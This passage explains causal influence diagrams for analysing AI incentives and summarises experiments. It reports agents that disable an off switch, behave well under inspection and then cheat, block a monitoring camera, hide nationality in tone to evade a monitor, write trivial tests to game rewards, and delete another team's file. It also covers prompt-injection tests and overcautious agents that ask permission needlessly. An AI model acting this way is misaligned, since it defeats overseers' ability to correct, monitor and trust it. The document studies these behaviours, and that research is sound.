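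Everitt and colleagues recommend repeating the analysis for several possible diagrams when the structure is uncertain, which is quick because the analysis needs no numbers. If all the diagrams rule out an incentive, the designer doesn't need to know which one is right. If they disagree, the designer should investigate the arrows on which they differ.

### When a single diagram does not fit

A diagram can describe the world correctly and still fail to predict an agent that has mistaken beliefs. Suppose a coincidence in the training data leads a system to believe that pressing a disconnected button raises its score. It will press the button even though the diagram has no path from that action to its utility. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that incentives often depend as much on an agent's beliefs as on reality. They point to the *networks of influence diagrams* that Gal and Pfeffer developed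 in 2008, which add nodes for agents' beliefs, but they leave the analysis of incentives in such networks to future work.

A fixed graph also works poorly when earlier events determine which variables affect which others. If a coin toss decided whether an engineer put weights on the gas cylinder's top or fixed it in place, pressure would determine volume in one case and volume would determine pressure in the other. A diagram containing both arrows would have a loop, which the definition forbids. When the possible arrows don't form a loop, the modeller can draw every arrow that might operate, but this produces more false alarms. Decision trees and game trees handle changing structure more naturally because each branch can have its own continuation, but they are much larger. Carey suggests developing tests for incentives on such trees.

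Influence diagrams assume that an agent values a decision for what it causes. Some agents might also treat their choices as evidence about things those choices don't cause. For example, two copies of one program might each have to choose, at the same moment and without communicating, whether to cooperate. No arrow runs from one copy's choice to the other's, so the diagram rules out any incentive to influence it. But a copy that reasons "if I cooperate, the other probably will too" may cooperate for that reason. Everitt and colleagues say that such agents may need a different theory of incentives.

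### What a correct diagram leaves open

Even with a correct diagram, ruling out an incentive means slightly different things for different tests. For value of information and value of control, it means the gain is zero whatever the numbers are. For an instrumental control incentive, it means no policy obtains any utility through its effect on the variable. For a response incentive, it means only that *some* optimal policy ignores the variable.

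In the redesigned grade predictor, the high school is hidden, so every prediction is right half the time. If the model still sees gender, a policy that predicts high grades for all men and low grades for all women is therefore optimal. The graph correctly rules out a response incentive on gender, but training could still produce this policy. To exclude it, the designer has to remove gender from the inputs.

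When a test does not rule an incentive out, the diagram does not show how strong the incentive is. The arrows would be the same whether clicks depended heavily on agitation or hardly at all. It would help to know how often the incentives that a diagram allows are actually present. Everitt and colleagues expected in 2019 that Meek's result on d-separation would carry over to incentives, but Carey still listed the question as open five years later.

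A direct adaptation fails, at least for value of information. The satellite receiver in the calorie example was informative but worth nothing when it was right 74% of the time. The same is true at any accuracy between 50% and the step count's 80%, even if the other numbers change slightly.

The difference is that connected variables are independent only by exact coincidence, whereas an observation has value only if it changes which option is best, and with two options a small change in the probabilities often won't do that. If the system could choose any intake on a continuous scale and lost points for squared error, almost any new information would shift the best choice, and a result like Meek's would be much more plausible. Such a result is also plausible for instrumental control incentives, whose definition requires only that two expected utilities differ. But it would show only that the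 difference is not exactly zero, and a designer needs to know whether it is large enough to matter. In simulations by Ashurst and colleagues, at most a fifth of warnings came with a gap above 0.01, which is a reason not to assume that it is.

### Software that builds diagrams

Researchers can build causal influence diagrams in code with PyCID, an open-source Python library that Fox and colleagues released in 2021. *Enhancing LLM Agent Safety via Causal Influence Prompting* has a language model draw the diagram. Before starting a task, the model calls functions based on PyCID that add nodes and arrows one at a time. Some utility nodes stand for helpfulness and others for safety, such as a node for privacy violations. Another function checks for loops and disconnected pieces. The program then turns the diagram into a written list and adds it to the agent's instructions. The agent can revise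 the diagram after every step.

The experiments used four models from 2024, all now much less capable than the best models. The table compares causal influence prompting with each benchmark's own safety prompt for agents based on GPT-4o.

| Measure | Safety prompt | Causal influence prompting |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk phone tasks refused | about 26% | 80% |
| Harmful coding tasks refused | 31% | 47% |
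| Harmful coding attacks that succeeded | 54% | 42% |
| Malicious instructions hidden in phone content that the agent resisted | 1 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

Much of the benefit on the phone tasks came from revising the diagram. When the agent kept its first diagram throughout, it refused only 37% of the high-risk tasks. In one task, the user asked the agent to follow a friend's suggestion in a text message, and the conversation turned out to be about planning a theft. The agent could not include this risk in its initial diagram but added it in the revision.

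The method roughly tripled the cost of each action and made some agents overcautious. On harmless phone tasks, success fell by up to 14% for two of the models, mainly because they asked for permission before reading messages. The method's protection also depended on the underlying model. Gemini 1.5 Pro resisted only one of the ten hidden instructions, and both it and Qwen2.5-72B sometimes added incorrect nodes to their diagrams in response to such instructions.

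These results don't show that the diagrams were correct, or that their arrows caused the improvement. The agent reads the diagram as text and reasons about the consequences of its actions, without ever applying a graphical test for incentives. A plain list of risks, updated at every step, might therefore have helped as much. The comparison with safety prompts doesn't test this possibility, because those prompts did not make the agent keep such a list.

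Vassend (2026), in *A Causal Markov Condition for Value*, offers a more formal proposal for getting from a causal graph to a complete influence diagram. He argues that causal knowledge should constrain what people value. For example, if someone learns that a pill has no effect on headaches, the value they place on taking it should no longer depend on whether they have one. The general condition is that once a variable's direct effects are known, the value it adds does not depend on anything else, except possibly its own causes.

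This leads to a mechanical procedure that starts with a causal graph and a list of the variables that matter in themselves, both supplied by the modeller. For each variable on the list, the procedure adds a utility node with arrows from the variable and from each of its direct effects. In Vassend's medical example, an antibiotic affects symptom relief and adverse reactions, which affect the length of a hospital stay and the patient's welfare. The antibiotic matters only for its effects, so it gets no utility node. The other four variables matter in themselves, so each gets one, and total utility is the sum of the four. If doctors later change the graph, they need to revise only the utilities of variables whose direct effects have changed.

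The procedure requires the graph to include every shared effect of any two variables. For example, someone may judge the value of orange juice without considering their medication, then learn that the two interact to cause a nasty side effect. The resulting diagram will be wrong until the graph includes that side effect. Vassend also assumes a single known graph without loops, so the method adds utilities to a causal structure that somebody has already worked out. The method is better suited to helping people with their own decisions, which was the original use of influence diagrams, than to analyzing a trained system, whose objective comes from its training.

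## Do trained systems behave as the diagrams predict?

Experiments can show whether trained systems resemble optimal ones closely enough for the graphical tests to be useful. They can't refute the tests themselves, which are theorems about optimal policies. The most informative case is a system that acts on an incentive its diagram rules out, because either the diagram is wrong or the system isn't maximising the utility in it. We learn much less when a system doesn't act on an incentive its diagram allows, because the particular probabilities and utilities may not produce the incentive or the system may not have learned to act on it yet.

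Much of the theory comes without evidence from trained systems. Carey describes the thesis that develops several of its concepts as conceptual and theoretical, with no experiments on AI systems.

### Why a trained system may fall short of the optimum

The optimal policy for the recommender that provokes its users is to show provocative posts, which get a click rate of 0.50, compared with 0.30 for neutral ones. A trained recommender might still show neutral posts because it cannot predict which posts will agitate which users, because it has never tried a provocative post, or because its training does not credit a post with its full effect. For example, if agitation raised clicks only on the following day, but training scored each post by its clicks within the hour, provoking users would increase total clicks but training would not reinforce it.

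*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) studies the lack of exploration in language-model agents, which often have to decide whether to give up a familiar action that has stopped working. Before reinforcement learning, the models in the study hedged, much like their training data. Reinforcement learning moved them towards the optimal policy, so they switched more when switching was the better choice and less when it wasn't. This supports using optimality as a rough guide to where training leads. But when the researchers made switching rare in the text the models first learned from, reinforcement learning made it rarer still, even though the models had an incentive to switch.

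### Learners that shift their own data

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) ran early experiments on training that credits only some of an action's effects. They studied systems that change the data they will later receive, as when a recommender drives away the users it finds hard to predict. They call an incentive for a behaviour *present* if the behaviour would improve performance, and *revealed* if a learner with enough capacity and training would pick it up more often than chance. An incentive that is present but not revealed is *hidden*. They point out that influence diagrams identify incentives that are present.

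One of their tests is a prisoner's dilemma that a learner plays against its own previous move. The rewards are:

| Previous move | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns 0.5 more now but lowers the next step's reward by 1. A learner that always cooperates therefore gets 0 per step, and one that always defects gets −0.5. Krueger and colleagues trained the learners to maximise only the current reward. In a diagram of that objective, no path runs from a move to utility through the next step, so the learner has no incentive to improve later rewards and should defect.

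Ordinary learners almost always behaved as the diagrams predict. Other runs added *population-based training*, which runs many learners in parallel and regularly overwrites the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations and frequent copying, the learners often cooperated, although each still adjusted only to the current reward. A learner that starts defecting among cooperators scores 0.5 once and −0.5 from then on, so the copying step soon favours the cooperators, which score 0.

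This result contradicts the diagram of a single move but not a diagram of the whole training process. The copying step selects policies, and a policy's score depends partly on what the same policy did at the previous step. If the decision node stands for the policy, a path runs from it through the previous move to the reward. Following Kenton and colleagues' advice to include training in the system being modelled would have revealed this path.

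Another result is harder to reconcile with the diagrams' predictions. A Q-learner with no copying step went on cooperating most of the time in 10 of 30 runs. It estimates the reward of each action by averaging what it has received, and it acts at random 10% of the time. After a spell of cooperation, a random defection earns 0.5, so the learner switches to defecting, earns −0.5 several times in a row, and switches back. In the 10 failed runs, the estimates for both actions stayed near −0.07. The learner had in effect attributed the consequences of its previous move to its current one.

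A system that learns badly can behave as if it had an incentive that its objective does not contain. Krueger and colleagues' example is contrived, though, because they had to start the learner with a cooperative first move and an invented memory of a bad defection. Without these, it always learned to defect.

Another experiment moved each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, so that another learner collected the benefit of any investment. In most settings, this brought cooperation close to the level of ordinary learners, but cooperation still reached 20% with only 10 learners and copying at every step.

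Their larger experiment used the news simulation in which Farquhar and colleagues later tested path-specific objectives. Population-based training made the recommenders accurate sooner, and users' interests changed faster and further. But when recommenders of equal accuracy were compared, users' interests changed more than under ordinary training only if the recommenders were right more than 60% of the time. Below that, they changed less. This fits the idea that a system needs a certain ability before it can exploit an incentive. The simulation assumes that people become more interested in whatever they see, so the results are evidence about the training method's effect, not about real readers.

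### Agents whose actions a person can override

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, used influence diagrams to predict how particular learning algorithms would behave, then trained them to test the predictions. In their setting, a person or a safety mechanism sometimes replaces the agent's chosen action with another. An agent could bring about situations where this happens less often, for instance by disabling its off switch. It could also adopt a policy that doesn't trigger the override, for instance by looking harmless to an inspector.

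Their diagrams show what each algorithm in effect optimises, which may differ from the world it learns in:

- Evolution strategies try out whole policies and keep those that earn the most. Overrides affect what a policy earns, so the diagram allows both kinds of adaptation.
- Q-learning assumes that the best-looking action always comes next, so it ignores overrides and learns the best policy for a world without them. The diagram allows neither adaptation.
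- Sarsa evaluates an action using the next one, which can mean two things when overrides are possible. *Virtual* Sarsa uses the action the policy would have taken, and its diagram is the same as Q-learning's. *Empirical* Sarsa uses the action that actually happened. It takes later overrides into account but not the current one, so it may avoid situations with overrides but has no reason to disguise its policy.

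In the main experiment, an agent chooses between doing a task in a simulation and doing it for real. In either setting, it can complete the task honestly or exploit a flaw in the reward. Honest work earns 0 in the simulation and 2 in reality, and exploiting the flaw earns 1 more in each setting. Before the real task, a supervisor runs the agent's policy in the simulation. If the policy exploits the flaw there, the supervisor aborts the real task and the agent gets −3. One time in ten, the agent ends up in the setting it did not choose.

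| Algorithm | Chooses | In the simulation | In reality | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, virtual Sarsa | Reality | Exploits | Tries to exploit | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploits | Tries to exploit | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategies | Reality | Works honestly | Exploits | 2.7 |

The values in the last column follow from the rules of the game. An agent that chose reality and always worked honestly would average 1.8. Each algorithm learned its own policy, which was the same in all 100 training runs and matched the algorithm's diagram. Evolution strategies produced an agent that behaves well under inspection and cheats afterwards. Langlois and Everitt argue that Q-learning and virtual Sarsa may be the best choices even though they earn the least, because they make the flaw in the reward obvious to the supervisor.

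In a small grid world with an off switch, evolution strategies and empirical Sarsa learned to disable the switch, while Q-learning and virtual Sarsa left it alone. In another grid world, the agent could drink whisky, which earned a small reward but made its later moves erratic. Q-learning and virtual Sarsa wrongly drank it, because they ignore interference with their actions even when it is harmful.

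The predictions succeeded because Langlois and Everitt derived each diagram from a mathematical analysis of the algorithm. A diagram of the environment alone would have been the same for all four algorithms, and would have suggested that all four might disable the switch. Langlois and Everitt's proofs require the agent to keep trying every action in every situation, which overrides can prevent, and apply to algorithms that store a separate estimate for each situation and action. A designer has no comparable proof of what training optimises in a large neural network that has gone through several kinds of training, and has to guess at the utility node.

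### Training that looks only one step ahead

*MONA* examines this question in language models, using the method from earlier sections that optimises one step at a time. Its theorem about influence diagrams predicts that an agent trained with this method has no control incentive on later states and rewards.

The paper uses the concept of an instrumental control incentive a little loosely. Its informal explanation, that an agent would do better if it could control a variable directly, describes value of control instead. The theorem also lists the current state among the things the agent has an incentive to control. In the paper's equations, the agent acts after seeing that state, so its action can't influence it, and only value of control applies. Neither point affects the claim about later states, which is the one that matters for safety.

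The experiments then compare the two training methods, using identical rewards for both. They check the behaviour we would expect from the diagram rather than the diagram itself, because they do not estimate any incentive. Two of the three environments use Gemini 1.5 Flash, a 2024 model, and have just two steps.

In the first experiment, the model writes test cases for a programming problem and then writes code to pass them. It is rewarded first for writing valid and correct tests, whether or not they are thorough, and then for the share of those tests that its code passes. With ordinary training, it learned to write correct but trivial tests and code that passed them without solving the problem, so its measured reward was high but its score on a separate set of good tests was low. With *MONA*, the measured reward was lower and the score on the good tests was higher. The model tried the trick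 under both kinds of training, so the difference does not come from a lack of exploration.

In the second, the model reviews loan applications. It rewrites each application without the applicant's nationality and then decides using only the rewritten version, while a monitor penalises any mention of nationality. The researchers constructed the data so that cash flow indicates the right decision 70% of the time and nationality always does. The ordinarily trained model soon stopped triggering the monitor but scored higher than should be possible without knowing nationality. It had learned to convey nationality through its tone. For a Welsh teacher whose income barely exceeded her expenses, it described her debts as very low relative to her income. For an English teacher with the same finances, it warned that she had very little disposable income.

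To confirm this, the researchers changed only the nationality on each application. The ordinary model's performance fell sharply, while the *MONA* model's was unaffected and stayed close to the best score achievable without nationality. This test applies the intervention that defines a response to a trained system. It shows that one policy responds to nationality, but not that every optimal policy would.

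In one version of this experiment, the researchers reversed the sign of the monitor's penalty by mistake, so the model would have earned more reward by mentioning nationality openly. It still hid the information in its tone. The researchers think the model already tended not to mention nationality before this training, and that this tendency affected what it tried. A diagram would have shown an incentive to write the nationality down, but the trained model did not act on it.

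The third environment is a grid in which an agent can block the camera that monitors it and score twice. The researchers varied how many steps ahead they trained the agent to look. The further ahead it looked, the more likely it was to block the camera. When they added noise to the approval scores, agents trained to look only one step ahead became less reliable at the task, and a somewhat longer horizon could restore good performance without leading the agent to block the camera.

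*MONA* earns less measured reward almost by definition, since it doesn't maximise the total. The real results improved in the programming task, where the measure was flawed, but they get worse when the measure is accurate. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move that experts took for a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. A *MONA* agent would be unlikely to learn such a move, because no supervisor would have approved of it in advance. The method also doesn't stop tricks that need only one step, such as code that looks up the expected answers to the tests. And it removes an incentive only from the training, so a model that had learned to cheat elsewhere could keep doing so.

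### How fully do language models use their abilities?

An optimal agent uses everything it can do in the service of its objective. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, measured how far language models are from this. Low performance alone doesn't settle the matter, because a model may be trying hard at something it is bad at. They therefore compare a model's performance with what its own abilities would allow. Write $V$ for the model's average return on a task, $V_{\text{random}}$ for the average return from random actions, and $V_{\text{able}}$ for the best average return possible at the model's level of ability. Then

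$$\text{goal-directedness}=\frac{V-V_{\text{random}}}{V_{\text{able}}-V_{\text{random}}}.$$

A score of 1 means the model does as well as its abilities permit, and 0 means it does no better than chance. This gives a weaker, more realistic version of the optimality assumption, in which the agent is optimal within its limits.

One task is to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. The blocks are between 5 and 10 cm high, and the model can measure each one any number of times, with an error of about 10%. When there are four blocks to choose from, a random pair averages 15 cm and the tallest pair averages 17 cm. Suppose a model averages 16.2 cm, but its measuring skill, tested separately, would allow it to average 16.8 cm (both figures are hypothetical). Its goal-directedness is then $(16.2-15)/(16.8-15) = 1.2/1.8 \approx 0.67$.

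The researchers tested eight models in the spring of 2025 on this task and three others. No model was fully goal-directed on the tasks that required measuring, though Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came close. Every model took fewer measurements of a block when finding its height was one step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and then built a poor tower without taking them. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped but did not close the gap.

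Further measurements carried no penalty and would have improved the model's choice, so they had positive value of information, as defined in earlier sections. A designer who assumed that the models would collect all the useful information they could get without penalty would have been wrong.

Everitt and colleagues point out another possible explanation for the result, that developers also trained the models to give short answers and finish quickly. If so, the diagram needs a second utility node for brevity, and a model that stops measuring early may be making a reasonable trade-off. The experiment measures how fully a model pursues the goal in its instructions, but it cannot show whether a shortfall comes from weak pursuit of that goal or from competing goals. The method also relies on tasks with cleanly separable parts, and all the tasks in the experiment involved stacking blocks.

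These models are now far behind the best, and no one seems to have repeated the same tests on current ones. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) goes further by changing the agent's environment in controlled ways, giving it tasks with several goals, and examining the model's internal representations. Such internal evidence could help identify an agent's objective when its behaviour fits more than one.

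### Cheating in current models

Tests from 2026 cover much more capable systems. The following paragraphs interpret these tests using influence diagrams that were not in the testers' reports.

The security company Gray Swan runs AI agents through ordinary tasks that they could complete by cheating. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports rates from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in shared storage deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using.

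Deleting the file frees space, which puts the file on a path from the agent's decision to its goal, and the diagram therefore allows an incentive to delete it. The diagram of this scenario is the same for every model, but one model cheated almost 80 times as often as another across the 25 scenarios, so an available incentive does not determine how often a system acts on it.

GPT-6.2 Astra probably didn't have the lowest cheating rate for lack of ability, because it is one of the most capable models. More plausibly, the models' training gave them different objectives. Some of them would then pursue more than the task's score, and a correct diagram for those models would have another utility node for staying within the rules. A model might also behave better because it recognises a test, as the agent trained with evolution strategies in effect did. Cheating rates alone can't distinguish between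 these explanations.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a narrower range of cheating rates in its tests of hacking ability, where it counts any banned or out-of-scope action that serves as a shortcut as cheating. Every model it checked attempted to cheat. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives rates over 475 runs per model, including 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 9.1% for Claude 4.7 Opus. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports AISI's conclusion that the details of a model's training, and not only its raw capability, substantially shape its cheating. This favours the explanation that the models have different objectives.

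Asking the models about their reasons doesn't help much. In AISI's experiments, the models did not consistently admit to attempted cheating, and described it as wrong less than half the time. Some may have misunderstood the rules.

An intervention like those in *Discovering Agents* would be more informative. An experimenter could run the same scenarios with a scoring system that the shortcut can't fool, and make this clear to the model. A model that cheats to raise its score should then stop. If it kept cheating at the same rate, the path from the shortcut to the score would not explain its behaviour.
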